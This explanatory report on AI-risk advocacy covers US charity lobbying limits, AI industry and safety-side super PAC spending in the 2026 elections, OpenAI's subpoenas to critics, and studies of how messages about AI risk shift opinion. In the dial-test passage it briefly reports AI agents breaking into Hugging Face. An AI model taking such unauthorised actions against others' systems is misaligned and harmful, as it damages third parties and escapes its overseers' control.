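| Leading the Future | Elections, for lighter rules | $125 million raised in 2025, by its own count | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman |

### What an American charity may do

The legal categories are named after sections of the American tax code. A 501(c)(3) is an ordinary charity, a 501(c)(4) is a "social welfare" organisation, and a 527, such as a political action committee, exists to influence elections. The IRS, the American tax authority, compares what each may do in a chart, and Chung gives the details.

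| | 501(c)(3) | 501(c)(4) | 527 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can donors deduct gifts from their taxable income? | Yes | No | No |
| Lobbying | Limited | Unlimited | Limited |
| Supporting candidates | Forbidden | Allowed, if not the main activity | Allowed |

Charities accept these limits in exchange for tax-deductible donations. Congress restricted their lobbying in 1934, apparently because it disliked subsidising donors who wanted to change the law. It banned them from supporting candidates in 1954, after Senator Lyndon Johnson proposed the ban on the Senate floor, with almost no debate.

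Organisations that want both tax-deductible donations and more freedom to lobby often set up a charity and a separate sister organisation. The Center for AI Safety, for example, has a separate Action Fund that lobbies. Donors who want the deduction give to the charity, while the sister organisation funds the lobbying that the charity must limit.

"Lobbying" here means trying to influence legislation, which is narrower than trying to influence policy. Chung notes that it generally excludes approaching courts, executive officials and regulators about matters other than legislation. A charity may spend as much as it likes on urging a state attorney general to block a company's restructuring or on filing a brief in a lawsuit, both of which AI campaigners have done.

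### The spending test for a $5 million charity

By default, a charity's lobbying must not be a "substantial part" of its activities, but no fixed percentage defines "substantial". The IRS considers all the circumstances, including volunteers' time. Most charities can instead choose the section 501(h) test, which considers only spending. The IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* gives the scale of spending limits for lobbying as a whole, and Chung gives the scale for grassroots lobbying, which means appeals to the public rather than to legislators.

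For a charity that spends $5 million a year on its charitable purposes, the allowances are:

| Part of the budget | All lobbying | Of which grassroots |
|---|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 20% = $100,000 | 5% = $25,000 |
| Second $500,000 | 15% = $75,000 | 3.75% = $18,750 |
| Third $500,000 | 10% = $50,000 | 2.5% = $12,500 |
| Remaining $3.5 million | 5% = $175,000 | 1.25% = $43,750 |
| **Total** | **$400,000** | **$100,000** |

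The charity can therefore spend 8% of its budget, or $400,000, on lobbying. It can use the full amount for its own meetings with legislators, or spend up to $100,000 of it (2% of its budget) on asking the public to lobby. This grassroots limit is always a quarter of the total allowance. The total stops growing at a budget of $17 million, where it reaches $1 million, so a very rich charity such as the Future of Life Institute can spend no more than $1 million on lobbying, including up to $250,000 on grassroots lobbying.

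If the $5 million charity spends $500,000 on lobbying, including $180,000 on public appeals, it exceeds the overall limit by $100,000 and the grassroots limit by $80,000. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), it owes a 25% tax on the larger excess, or $25,000. The more serious penalty is losing its tax exemption, which happens if it normally spends more than 150% of either limit, judged over about four years. Its total spending is below the overall threshold of $600,000, but its spending on public appeals is above the grassroots threshold of $150,000. If this were a typical year, the charity could lose its exemption because of the appeals alone.

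The spending test suits groups with many volunteers, because unpaid time doesn't count as spending. If a charity sent hundreds of volunteers to knock on doors for a bill, only the money it spent on recruiting and training them and printing petitions would count. Yet fewer than 2% of eligible charities had chosen this test, according to a 2012 law-review article that Chung cites.

### When a film counts as lobbying

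Under current federal rules, a film or video that a charity using the spending test releases to the public is grassroots lobbying only if it refers to specific legislation, takes a view on that legislation, and encourages people to act on it (eCFR, *Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications*). Arguing for regulation is not enough on its own. Encouragement includes telling viewers to contact a legislator, showing a legislator's phone number, supplying a petition to send, or naming the legislators who are undecided.

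"Specific legislation" includes a proposal that nobody has introduced yet, if the charity supports or opposes it. A treaty, however, counts as legislation only once the President's representative starts negotiating it, so until then an American charity can campaign for a treaty on AI without using any of its lobbying allowance.

Most documentaries about AI would not meet even the first condition. In an official example that resembles their campaigns, a pamphlet asks readers to join an organisation and "get involved in the fight against drugs", and mentions that the organisation supports a particular bill. The pamphlet isn't lobbying, because it doesn't encourage readers to contact legislators about the bill. By the same reasoning, a charity can ask people to watch *The AI Doc*, share it and host a screening. If its discussion guide also told viewers to phone their senators in support of a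 named AI bill, the guide would count as lobbying.

A charity's film can name a bill and take sides, so long as it gives viewers enough of the facts to reach their own conclusion and doesn't tell them to contact anyone. One example in the rules is a pair of television programmes about pesticides, one for restrictions and one against. Together they count as balanced if the charity broadcasts both within six months at similarly popular times, but not if it shows the programme it favours at 8 on a Thursday evening and the other at 7 on a Sunday morning.

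The cost of making a film can also become a lobbying cost later. For example, a charity might make a film that endorses a bill but doesn't ask viewers to do anything, then two months later send it to 10,000 people with a letter urging them to write to their senators. Whatever the charity spent making the film in the previous six months may then count as grassroots lobbying, along with the cost of the mailing. The charity can keep the production costs from counting by showing the film at least as widely without the appeal.

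The grassroots lobbying allowance is so small that the cost of a single video could exceed it. If a $5 million charity spent $126,000 on a video, as 80,000 Hours did, and the video counted as grassroots lobbying, the charity would exceed its grassroots allowance for the year.

Under a stricter rule, paid advertisements in the two weeks before a vote on a highly publicised bill can count as lobbying even if they do not ask people to contact anyone. The rule covers television, radio, billboards, and general newspapers and magazines, but its list does not include the internet, so it leaves out YouTube, where much of the video campaigning about AI takes place.

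All these limits apply only to a charity's own spending. Focus Features is a business, so it may release a film that tells its audience to phone Congress about a bill. The limits also do not apply to the groups that entered the 2026 elections.

### The money in the 2026 elections

A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, as long as it doesn't give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, is the largest one set up to promote the AI industry's interests. Its network includes Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. Leading the Future favours preemption, a federal rule that would stop the states from making or enforcing their own AI laws.

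*AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) summarises an investigation by The Intercept into where the money came from. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm invests heavily in AI, gave $12.5 million each in 2025. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave $25 million between them. The network also has a nonprofit arm, Build American AI, that can pay for issue advertisements without naming its donors.

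Leading the Future's size depends on which figure is used. It announced commitments of $140 million and later said it had raised $125 million in 2025, but the main committee's filing showed only $50.3 million raised directly. The network had spent at least $54 million by the end of the elections, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

Public First Action and its affiliated super PACs support candidates who want stricter rules. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that Public First Action had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Public First puts its election spending at more than $63 million. The side that wanted more regulation therefore outspent the side that wanted less, largely because one AI company disagreed with the other network's donors.

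Those totals come mostly from the groups themselves. The totals in election filings up to 20 October are lower, according to UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*, a summary of a CNBC report. The Leading the Future network had reported about $34 million of independent spending on federal races, and groups that favour stronger safeguards had reported $39 million. Part of the difference is spending in the last two weeks of the campaign. State races probably account for some of the rest, since federal filings would not include the more than $2 million that Leading the Future spent on advertisements for Byron Donalds, a candidate for governor of Florida.

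Most of the money went into primaries, in which parties choose their candidates. The Intercept found that the two biggest networks had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general elections. Few people vote in primaries, so advertising has a better chance of making a difference, which is roughly the explanation Leading the Future gave. The Intercept thought the industry had also pulled back once it saw how the public felt about AI and data centres. Both explanations could be true.

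The races below are among those in which the spending was largest or most contested.

| Race | Leading the Future network | Groups for stricter rules | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's 12th district, Democratic primary | $8.3 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores | Bores lost, 35% to 39% |
| South Carolina, Senate | More than $4.1 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | — | Graham lost |
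| Florida's 25th district | $310,000 for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat) in the primary | $857,000 for Scott Singer (Republican), $740,000 against a primary rival | Moskowitz won |
| Montana's 1st district | Supported Aaron Flint (Republican) | Opposed Flint | Flint lost |
| North Carolina, House | Supported Laurie Buckhout (Republican) | — | Buckhout won the primary, lost in November |
| Illinois, House, Democratic primary | More than $1 million for Melissa Bean | — | Bean won |
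| California, House | — | $3 million to a committee for Scott Wiener (Democrat) | Wiener won |
| California, House | — | Opposed Jimmy Gomez, $300,000 for his challenger | Gomez lost |

The spending against Gomez came from the Guardrails Alliance, a separate group that opposes candidates the AI industry supports. It spent more than $1 million against Gomez and Flint combined, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Several other Republicans whom Public First supported also lost. Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* reports that Leading the Future spent $1.4 million in four Texas primaries, where its Republican candidates all won or reached a runoff.

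Leading the Future's best-known success was the defeat of Bores, who had written New York's AI safety law. But he lost by four points even though his supporters spent nearly twice as much as his opponents, so it is hard to say what either side's advertising achieved. After the race, OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future.

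Leading the Future supported 48 congressional candidates, of whom at least 41 (about 85%) won. Public First supported 17, of whom 10 (59%) won. Leading the Future was not necessarily better at winning elections, because many of its candidates had little record on AI and ran in safe seats, where they were likely to win even without its money.

Helping someone to win doesn't guarantee their support either. Donalds came out in favour of state AI regulations that Leading the Future's donors opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails. But NDTV Profit notes that access to legislators is most useful for blocking a law, which is much easier than passing one. Public First's winners include Wiener and Colorado's Manny Rutinel, who each wrote a major state AI law. Both were committed to regulation before it supported them, so its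 money may have changed who sits in Congress without changing anyone's opinion.

Both networks were small compared with some other political donors but large compared with the advocacy nonprofits. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, spent $166 million, and Musk alone spent more than $445 million. A charity with a $5 million budget may legally spend up to $100,000 a year asking the public to support bills, and it may not spend any money for or against a candidate. Think Big spent $8.3 million against Bores, 83 times the charity's $100,000 limit.

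Companies also lobby legislators directly, including in non-election years. In 2024 OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying and Anthropic $720,000. Meta reported about $24 million, but that figure covers many subjects besides AI.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

Elon Musk was suing OpenAI over its plan to restructure from a nonprofit-controlled company into a more conventional business. In 2025 OpenAI used the lawsuit to subpoena documents from at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). They included Encode, the Midas Project and the Future of Life Institute.

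A sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena from OpenAI to Nathan Calvin at home as he and his wife sat down to dinner. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments, and Calvin accepted that OpenAI might reasonably ask about its funders and any contact with Musk. He said there had been no contact and that Musk had never given Encode money. He objected that the subpoena also sought his private messages about SB 53 while legislators were still debating it. Encode refused to hand over the messages, and Calvin said OpenAI never replied to Encode's objection. He believed the company was using the lawsuit to intimidate people who wanted to regulate it.

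Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called the subpoena routine. He said that Encode had joined the dispute on Musk's side without fully disclosing its funding, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was behind it. Deputies often deliver legal papers part-time, he said, and this one had phoned ahead. He also said that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only submitted comments on making it consistent with other standards.

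Kwon also published the requests. The blogger thezvi reproduces them in *OpenAI #15*, along with both men's statements, and fiercely criticises OpenAI. Most of the nine requests concern Musk, Encode's funding or the bid to buy OpenAI. The seventh is for all documents and communications about SB 53 or its possible effect on OpenAI, "including" any that involve Musk. Read literally, that covers all of Encode's work on the bill. Kwon replied that lawyers usually begin with broad wording and then negotiate. That is true of many lawsuits, but it doesn't explain why a question about Musk's influence needed to mention the bill in such general terms.

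OpenAI's explanation fits the Midas Project less well, because Johnston says neither he nor his organisation had any part in the lawsuit. They had campaigned against the restructuring and published a critical 50-page report on the company. OpenAI subpoenaed everything they had on its governance and investors, which Johnston said in practice meant a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee they had spoken to. Kwon answered that several organisations, "some of them suddenly newly formed", had backed Musk's opposition to the restructuring, which raised questions about their funding. Johnston replied that the Midas Project was 19 months old, had never taken money from Musk, and would have said so if asked.

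Nobody outside OpenAI can know why it chose these targets. Its suspicion of the Future of Life Institute at least had some basis, since Musk had given it $10 million in 2015 and signed its pause letter. But in its published requests, OpenAI sought far more than evidence of Musk's involvement.

The subpoenas did not stop SB 53 from becoming law in September 2025 or either group from criticising the company. They still burdened the organisations, which had one and three employees. Johnston later said that insurance brokers had refused to cover the Midas Project after reading about the case, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics' Houses With Threats and Demands*.

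## Experiments on how messages about AI risk change people's views

Campaigners pay for videos, letters and advertisements because they expect them to change what people think about AI. The best way to test this is a randomised experiment, because random assignment makes the groups similar, on average, apart from the message they receive. Most studies of messages about AI risk are not randomised experiments. One large randomised experiment used news headlines.

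### Five headlines about extinction

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the distraction hypothesis, the claim that talk of existential risk draws attention away from present harms. The two University of Zurich political scientists ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses before collecting any data so that they could not choose afterwards which ones to report as predictions.

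Hoes and Gilardi had some participants read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read five about AI's present harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the sets would differ in subject but not in tone. All participants then rated statements about what AI might do.

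In Study 1, the researchers asked participants whether AI was likely to cause, or capable of causing, each outcome. They later thought this question confused an outcome's probability with its severity, so in Study 2 they asked separately about its likelihood within ten years and its impact if it happened. In Study 3, they asked all three questions. The table shows how much people who had read the existential-risk headlines differed from the control group.

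| What people rated | Study 1: 3,000 Americans | Study 2: 1,500 Americans, 1,500 Britons | Study 3: 4,800 Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28 (p below 0.01) | — | +0.25 (p = 0.01) |
| The same (1 to 10) | — | — | +0.31 (p = 0.25) |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 (p below 0.01) | — | +0.12 (p = 0.22) |
| The same (1 to 10) | — | — | +0.14 (p = 0.56) |
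| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | — | +0.36 (p = 0.37) | +0.07 (p = 0.71) |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | — | −0.42 (p = 0.051) | +0.11 (p = 0.67) |

The p value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually take a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, so at that threshold three or four would look true by chance even if all were false. The table therefore gives p values adjusted for the number of tests.

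The headlines made existential catastrophe seem more plausible. A rise of 0.28 on the five-point scale is equivalent to 28 in every 100 readers moving up one point and the rest not changing their answers. The evidence from the ten-point scale is weaker.

If the distraction hypothesis were right, the figures in the last four rows should be negative. Only one is, the −0.42 from Study 2, and it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. A critic of existential-risk campaigns could fairly have cited it in May 2024. Three weeks later, Study 3 used the same question with a larger sample and found a small rise. The published p value implies a margin of error of about ±0.29 on that rise, so Study 3 is hard to reconcile with a fall as large as 0.42, but it is compatible with a fall of about 0.1. Study 3 also had no British participants, so a real effect among the British half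 of Study 2 remains possible.

The distraction hypothesis therefore looks wrong about what individuals think just after reading the news. In Study 3, people thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read. But a survey respondent can rate both risks as high, whereas editors and foundations have to divide limited space and money between them. The claim that institutions get distracted needs other evidence.

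Even with random assignment, people who are asked about extinction just after reading five headlines about it may guess what answer the researchers hope for and adjust their own. Psychologists call this a demand effect. It could account for part of the rise in the top rows, since the control group had read nothing that hinted at such an answer. It is a poor explanation for why concern about present harms did not fall.

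### The "Doomsday" packet

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether it matters if writers describe AI in human terms, such as "how they think" for the mechanisms behind a model. Between January and May 2026, they randomly assigned Americans on Prolific to read one of five packets of articles, each seven or eight pages long, and surveyed them before and after. After they dropped anyone who failed a reading test, 815 people remained. Four of the packets were neutral explainers, with or without the human terms, and the choice of words made little or no difference to people's views.

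The fifth packet, called Doomsday, consisted of excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and major harms to society. The researchers included it to check that a single session could move opinion at all. Ninety-seven people read it and passed the test.

Hou and colleagues report their results as Bayes factors. A Bayes factor of 10 means that the data are ten times as probable if opinion changed as they are if it did not. People became more negative about whether AI is good or bad for society (Bayes factor 147,324) and less confident that testing can make AI safe (about 37). The results favoured no change in whether people blamed users or developers for AI's mistakes, or in whether they expected AI to replace human workers. The result was inconclusive for loss of human control, the topic closest to existential risk.

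A Bayes factor measures the strength of the evidence, not the size of the change, so 147,324 does not mean that people's views changed enormously. The analysis also compares the Doomsday readers only with their own earlier answers, although it could have compared them with readers of the neutral packets. This matters most for the result on safety testing, because those questions differed before and after the reading, and everyone got them in the same order. If the later questions tended to get more doubtful answers, confidence would have appeared to fall whatever people had read. The question about society was the same both times, so that result, which is also the stronger of the two, is more trustworthy.

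### Before and after, without a control group

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit that tries to raise public awareness of existential risks, has used a simpler design called a pre-post study, in which people answer questions, see a message, and answer the same questions again. Its first round, in December 2022, consisted of ten surveys of 50 people each in the United States and the Netherlands. Each survey used one article or video, such as a CNN report on Stephen Hawking's warnings or a clip by the YouTuber PewDiePie. Across all 500 people, the average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

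The group also asked people, before and after the article or video, to name the three events most likely to cause human extinction. Depending on the article or video, between 26% and 64% of participants added AI to their list or moved it up. This is weak evidence of persuasion. More than 90% had not listed AI the first time, so their answers about it could only change in that direction. People who have just read or watched something about AI will also have AI in mind, whether or not the material convinced them.

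In April 2023 the Observatory tested seven more items on 350 Americans. The average estimate rose by 4 to 11 points after each one. The group concluded that reputable outlets are more persuasive, since fewer participants trusted Fox News than trusted CNN or The Economist, and the Fox items did relatively badly on most measures. But trust in the outlet can't explain why two essays in Time had such different effects. Eliezer Yudkowsky's call to shut down AI development raised the average by 11 points, the largest increase, while an essay co-written by the Observatory's director, Otto Barten, raised it by about 4, one of the smallest. To isolate the effect of trust, researchers would have to show people the same text under different outlets' names.

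A more recent pre-post study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), reports the views of the audience at a public lecture at Harvard. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk there about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising common objections, and the audience asked questions afterward. The speaker and the moderator are the paper's only authors.

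About 180 people came, and 89 of them can be matched across both surveys. They estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if its developers carried on largely unimpeded. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most of the 89 (54 people) gave the same answer twice, while 29 moved up and 6 moved down. The median rose more, from 50% to 70%, but the survey offered only seven ranges, so the median could only move by whole ranges.

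| How much people had heard about the subject before | Number | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The remaining person had heard nothing. The downward shift among experts comes from two people, so it could easily be chance. The broader pattern, that newcomers' views shift most, seems more solid, but the survey asked about prior knowledge only after the event. Someone who found the talk eye-opening might have decided afterward that they had known very little.

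Kestin and Soares calculate that the data are 3,734 times as likely if the event tended to push people upward as they are if shifts in either direction were equally likely. This almost rules out chance, but not the biases that come with this kind of study, several of which they list.

### How answers can shift without the message persuading anyone

The most obvious bias at Harvard is self-selection. The audience had chosen to attend an evening talk on why AI might kill everyone, and their average estimate beforehand was 50.5%. AI researchers who were asked almost the same question in a 2023 survey gave an average of 16.2% and a median of 5%. The Harvard audience may have been unusually open to the speaker, so we can infer little from its 6-point shift about how a random audience would respond. The Observatory's participants were less self-selected, because they had signed up for paid surveys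 in general.

People also self-select by dropping out. Of the 129 people who filled in the first Harvard survey, 40 did not complete the second. If their views did not change, the average shift for all 129 was about 4.4 points instead of 6.4.

Demand effects are probably a bigger problem in pre-post studies than in the Zurich experiments. A person who answers 10%, watches a video about AI wiping out humanity, and then sees the same question again knows what the video was for. They may change their answer to be a good participant or to show that they were listening. Harvard's anonymous polling makes disagreeing less embarrassing but does not hide the study's purpose.

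The wording of a question can also inflate a message's apparent effect, as a pilot study by a campaigner shows. In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson had 100 people read one of four short texts about catastrophic AI risk, then asked whether the reading had affected their concern. The reading and questions took about three minutes. Three of the five possible answers were degrees of "more concerned", and only one was "less concerned". Seventy-nine per cent said they were more concerned. Twenty of the participants were Wilson's friends and family. He hadn't measured anyone's concern beforehand, so the 79% reflects only what participants told him about the effect of the texts. At Harvard, where people answered the same question twice, only a third gave a higher answer after an hour.

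A control group would deal with several of these problems. Suppose the Observatory had asked another 500 people for their estimates, shown them a video about volcanoes, and asked again. If their average estimate for AI had risen from 13.5% to 16% just because they had thought about extinction for ten minutes, then only 4.3 of the 6.8 points would be due to the messages about AI.

Researchers can also choose a control message that makes the study's purpose equally easy to guess in both groups. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this in *The As-If Machine*, in two experiments on science funding and satellite security. One group used an AI system to write a story about how a problem would affect their own lives, while another read a ready-made story on the same subject, supporting the same view. A demand effect should then raise both groups' answers by a similar amount and cancel out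 when the groups are compared.

Even so, the pre-post results may be roughly right. An increase of 6.8 points on a scale from 0 to 100 is about 7% of its length, as is the 0.28 that Hoes and Gilardi found on a scale from 1 to 5. The questions were different and the match may be a coincidence (their ten-point scale gave about half as much). But their randomised experiment found an effect of the same order with a very brief message, so it would be surprising if the longer articles and videos had no effect.

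### Warnings from experts, and counterarguments

Campaigners often point out that leading scientists are worried about AI, which was the purpose of the 2023 extinction statement, but it isn't clear that this persuades many people. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a survey in which Americans read various arguments for AI risk, along with a control argument. The appeal to expert opinion did worst at raising people's estimates of the risk. Arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of hand did best, ahead of those about dangerous new agents. Participants rated every argument, including the control, between 2 and 3 for how compelling it was, so a middling rating in such a survey may only reflect politeness.

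The survey also showed some people counterarguments. According to an AI-written summary on the news site PulseAugur, people who saw both sides lowered their estimates more often than they raised them, while those who saw only the argument raised theirs by an average of 1.3%. AI Impacts calls it "a casual little survey", so its numbers deserve little weight. But if counterarguments do have this effect, a film that includes both optimists and people who fear the worst, as *The AI Doc* does, might frighten its audience less than a one-sided clip would, provided it gives both a fair hearing. The Harvard event is evidence against this, since the average rose despite Kestin's objections, although Soares was there to answer them.

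In the summer of 2026, the research firm Engagious ran dial tests, in which people in focus groups turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each passage. Its report, *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), covers two rounds with conservative and liberal men and women. In July, participants heard that they should take catastrophic risks seriously because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, the firm replaced the warnings with an account of OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the attack, many were horrified, and the risks no longer seemed far-fetched to them.

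The report contains no scores, and the firm changed other parts of the script between the rounds, so the story of the attack may not account for the whole effect. The report's most useful finding for lobbyists may be that people in the July round supported six specific policies, including incident reports and an emergency "kill switch", whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. This suggests that a campaign could win support for a law without first persuading anyone that AI might end civilisation.

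AI experts' views seem hard to change. Severin Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, randomly gave researchers and engineers one of three warnings about advanced technology or, as a baseline, a WIRED article that mentioned neither existential risk nor human-level AI. Their opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but the shift was too small to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text, which is too few to detect anything but a large effect. The result fits the Harvard table, in which eight of the ten self-described experts did not change their views.

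### Ranking messages against each other

A campaign with one advertising budget may care more about which message works best than about whether a given message works. Researchers usually test this with maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Participants see several small sets of messages and choose the most and least compelling in each. Researchers then use these choices to rank all the messages.

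Suppose a test has only four messages, about jobs, children, weapons and extinction. If a person picks jobs as the most compelling and extinction as the least, those two choices show how they rank five of the six possible pairs. Jobs ranks above the other three, and children and weapons both rank above extinction. Only the order of children and weapons is unknown.

| Message | Chosen as most compelling | Chosen as least compelling | Score |
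|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 45 | 5 | +40 |
| Children | 35 | 10 | +25 |
| Weapons | 15 | 25 | −10 |
| Extinction | 5 | 60 | −55 |

The score is the second column minus the third. Researchers often fit a statistical model to the same choices instead. MaxDiff has advantages over asking people to rate each message from 1 to 10 because it makes them choose between messages. When people rate messages, many give everything a high rating, and a generous person's 6 may mean the same as a severe person's 4.

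Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 Americans for the Seismic Foundation on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote three messages on each of six themes, 18 in all. Each person answered 15 questions, each showing four messages picked at random, and chose the messages most likely to make them act. Each message appeared on average about three times per person and about 3,500 times in total.

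Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Those about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, those about inequality and mental health did worse, and those about existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, although it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Each theme had only three messages, so one weak message could pull down its average. A single line, in which a speaker says that AI was a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real, greatly lowered the score for mental health. The result for children is more dependable because all three messages did well.

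A message with a low rank can still have an effect. Scores like those in the example always add up to zero, because every choice of a best message comes with a choice of a worst one. Even if all four messages worked well, one would come last. Suppose that 10 people in 100 sign a petition when they have seen no message. After the messages about jobs, children, weapons and extinction, the numbers might be 24, 22, 20 and 18, or they might be 12, 11, 10 and 6. Both cases could produce the ranking in the table, but the extinction message nearly doubles the number of signatures in the first case and reduces it in the second. MaxDiff cannot distinguish the two cases, because everyone in the test sees messages.

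The ranking and the Zurich experiments are therefore compatible. Headlines about extinction can raise people's estimates of existential risk, as Hoes and Gilardi found, while a message about jobs is still the better way to get them to phone a senator. But the jobs theme may produce less action than its top rank implies, because people were guessing about their own future behaviour. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people who cared a great deal about jobs rarely connected this with politics and tended to think that retraining was their own responsibility.

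### Why people might resist messages about extinction

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for the poor showing of existential risk:

- **Avoiding thoughts of death.** According to terror management theory, people who are reminded that they will die protect themselves by dismissing the message and holding more firmly to what they already believe.
- **Misjudging exponential growth.** Something that doubles every four months will be 512 times as large after three years. Someone who expects it to grow by the same amount every four months will predict only a tenfold increase, and will think that a forecast of rapid AI progress is fantasy.
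- **Lack of personal connection.** People engage more readily with information that they can relate to their own lives. Nobody has lived through an AI takeover, but every parent can imagine losing a child.

These ideas come from research on other subjects, and the MaxDiff test was not designed to separate them. Its results still give some reason to doubt that people were mainly avoiding thoughts of death. Messages about weapons of mass destruction are also about mass death, and avoidance should have made them do about as badly as messages about extinction, yet they beat messages about inequality and mental health. People who read the extinction headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's experiment didn't dismiss them either, at least on average.

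Personal connection has better support, although making a risk feel personal doesn't guarantee that people will want anything done about it. In the experiments by Ashkinaze and colleagues, writing a story about one's own life made a remote problem feel closer than reading a ready-made story did, by 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites. The effect on policy views, compared with reading the ready-made story, was much less consistent, at 0.16 standard deviations for science funding and 0.54 for satellites. Compared with writing about something unrelated, the effect on support for science funding was too small to distinguish from chance. People who knew less about the subject tended to shift more, as at Harvard.

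Telling people that a danger is closer may not make them more worried. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* reports a March 2024 experiment by the political scientist Anil Menon and a colleague named Zhang. They told randomly chosen groups that experts expected job-threatening AI to arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. People given the early date were not significantly more alarmed than those given the late one. This casts some doubt on campaigns that stress how little time is left, and on the idea that the public would be alarmed if it understood how fast AI is progressing. The result is compatible with the high rank of jobs in the MaxDiff test, because people can care about job losses and still ignore the predicted date.

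Extinction messages may have done poorly in 2025 because they seemed implausible. Trippenbach and colleagues worried that science fiction leads people to think of AI takeover as entertainment. After hearing about a real attack by AI agents, participants in the August 2026 dial tests brought up *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, but they didn't treat the danger as a joke. The MaxDiff test, in which existential risk came last, took place nine months before that attack. It is unclear whether existential risk would come last again if the test were repeated.

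### Whole films and lasting effects

No experiment seems to have compared people shown a complete documentary about AI risk with a control group. In 2023 the Observatory called for research on documentaries, but its own videos were news items and YouTube clips. The closest randomised work with video used short informational films that were not about risk. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), researchers showed people videos that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, then asked what mental abilities these systems have. The companion framing affected people's answers, so a short video can change what people believe about AI.

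Extrapolating from five headlines to a 104-minute film would be risky. A film has more time to make its case and can make viewers care about a director who is about to become a father. Its length also leaves more room for people who disagree, and viewers may get bored.

These studies also don't show how long the effects last. Hoes and Gilardi, Hou and colleagues, and Kestin and Soares all asked their questions within minutes or hours of the message. The Observatory cited earlier research suggesting that about half of such an effect persists, but did not follow up with its participants. If half of its 6.8-point effect persisted, the average estimate would settle at about 17%. A campaign needs the change to last until people next have a chance to vote or write a letter, which could be months.

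The missing experiment would not be very expensive. One group would watch *The AI Doc* and the other a film of similar length on another subject. Detecting a rise from 40% to 50% in the share of people who think AI could cause extinction would require about 385 people in each group. If a third dropped out before a follow-up survey a month later, the study would have to start with about 1,150 people in total. Hou and colleagues paid participants $16.50 for what they expected to be an hour's work. At that rate, paying 1,150 people for two hours each would cost about $38,000, less than a third of what 80,000 Hours spent on a single video.

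## What studies of earlier issue documentaries found

Researchers have studied the effects of whole films about gas drilling, climate change, health care and nuclear war. Some tracked the films' effects on purchases, protests and local laws, which nobody has yet done for a film about AI.

### *Gasland* and the bans on fracking

Fracking extracts gas by pumping water, sand and chemicals into rock at high pressure. Josh Fox's documentary *Gasland* (2010) argues that it contaminates drinking water. In the film's best-known scenes, people who live near gas wells set fire to their tap water. HBO broadcast the film in June 2010, and local groups then showed it in libraries, schools and small cinemas. The producers claim that 150,000 people in 250 cities saw it, somewhat more than the number who probably bought cinema tickets for *The AI Doc* in America.

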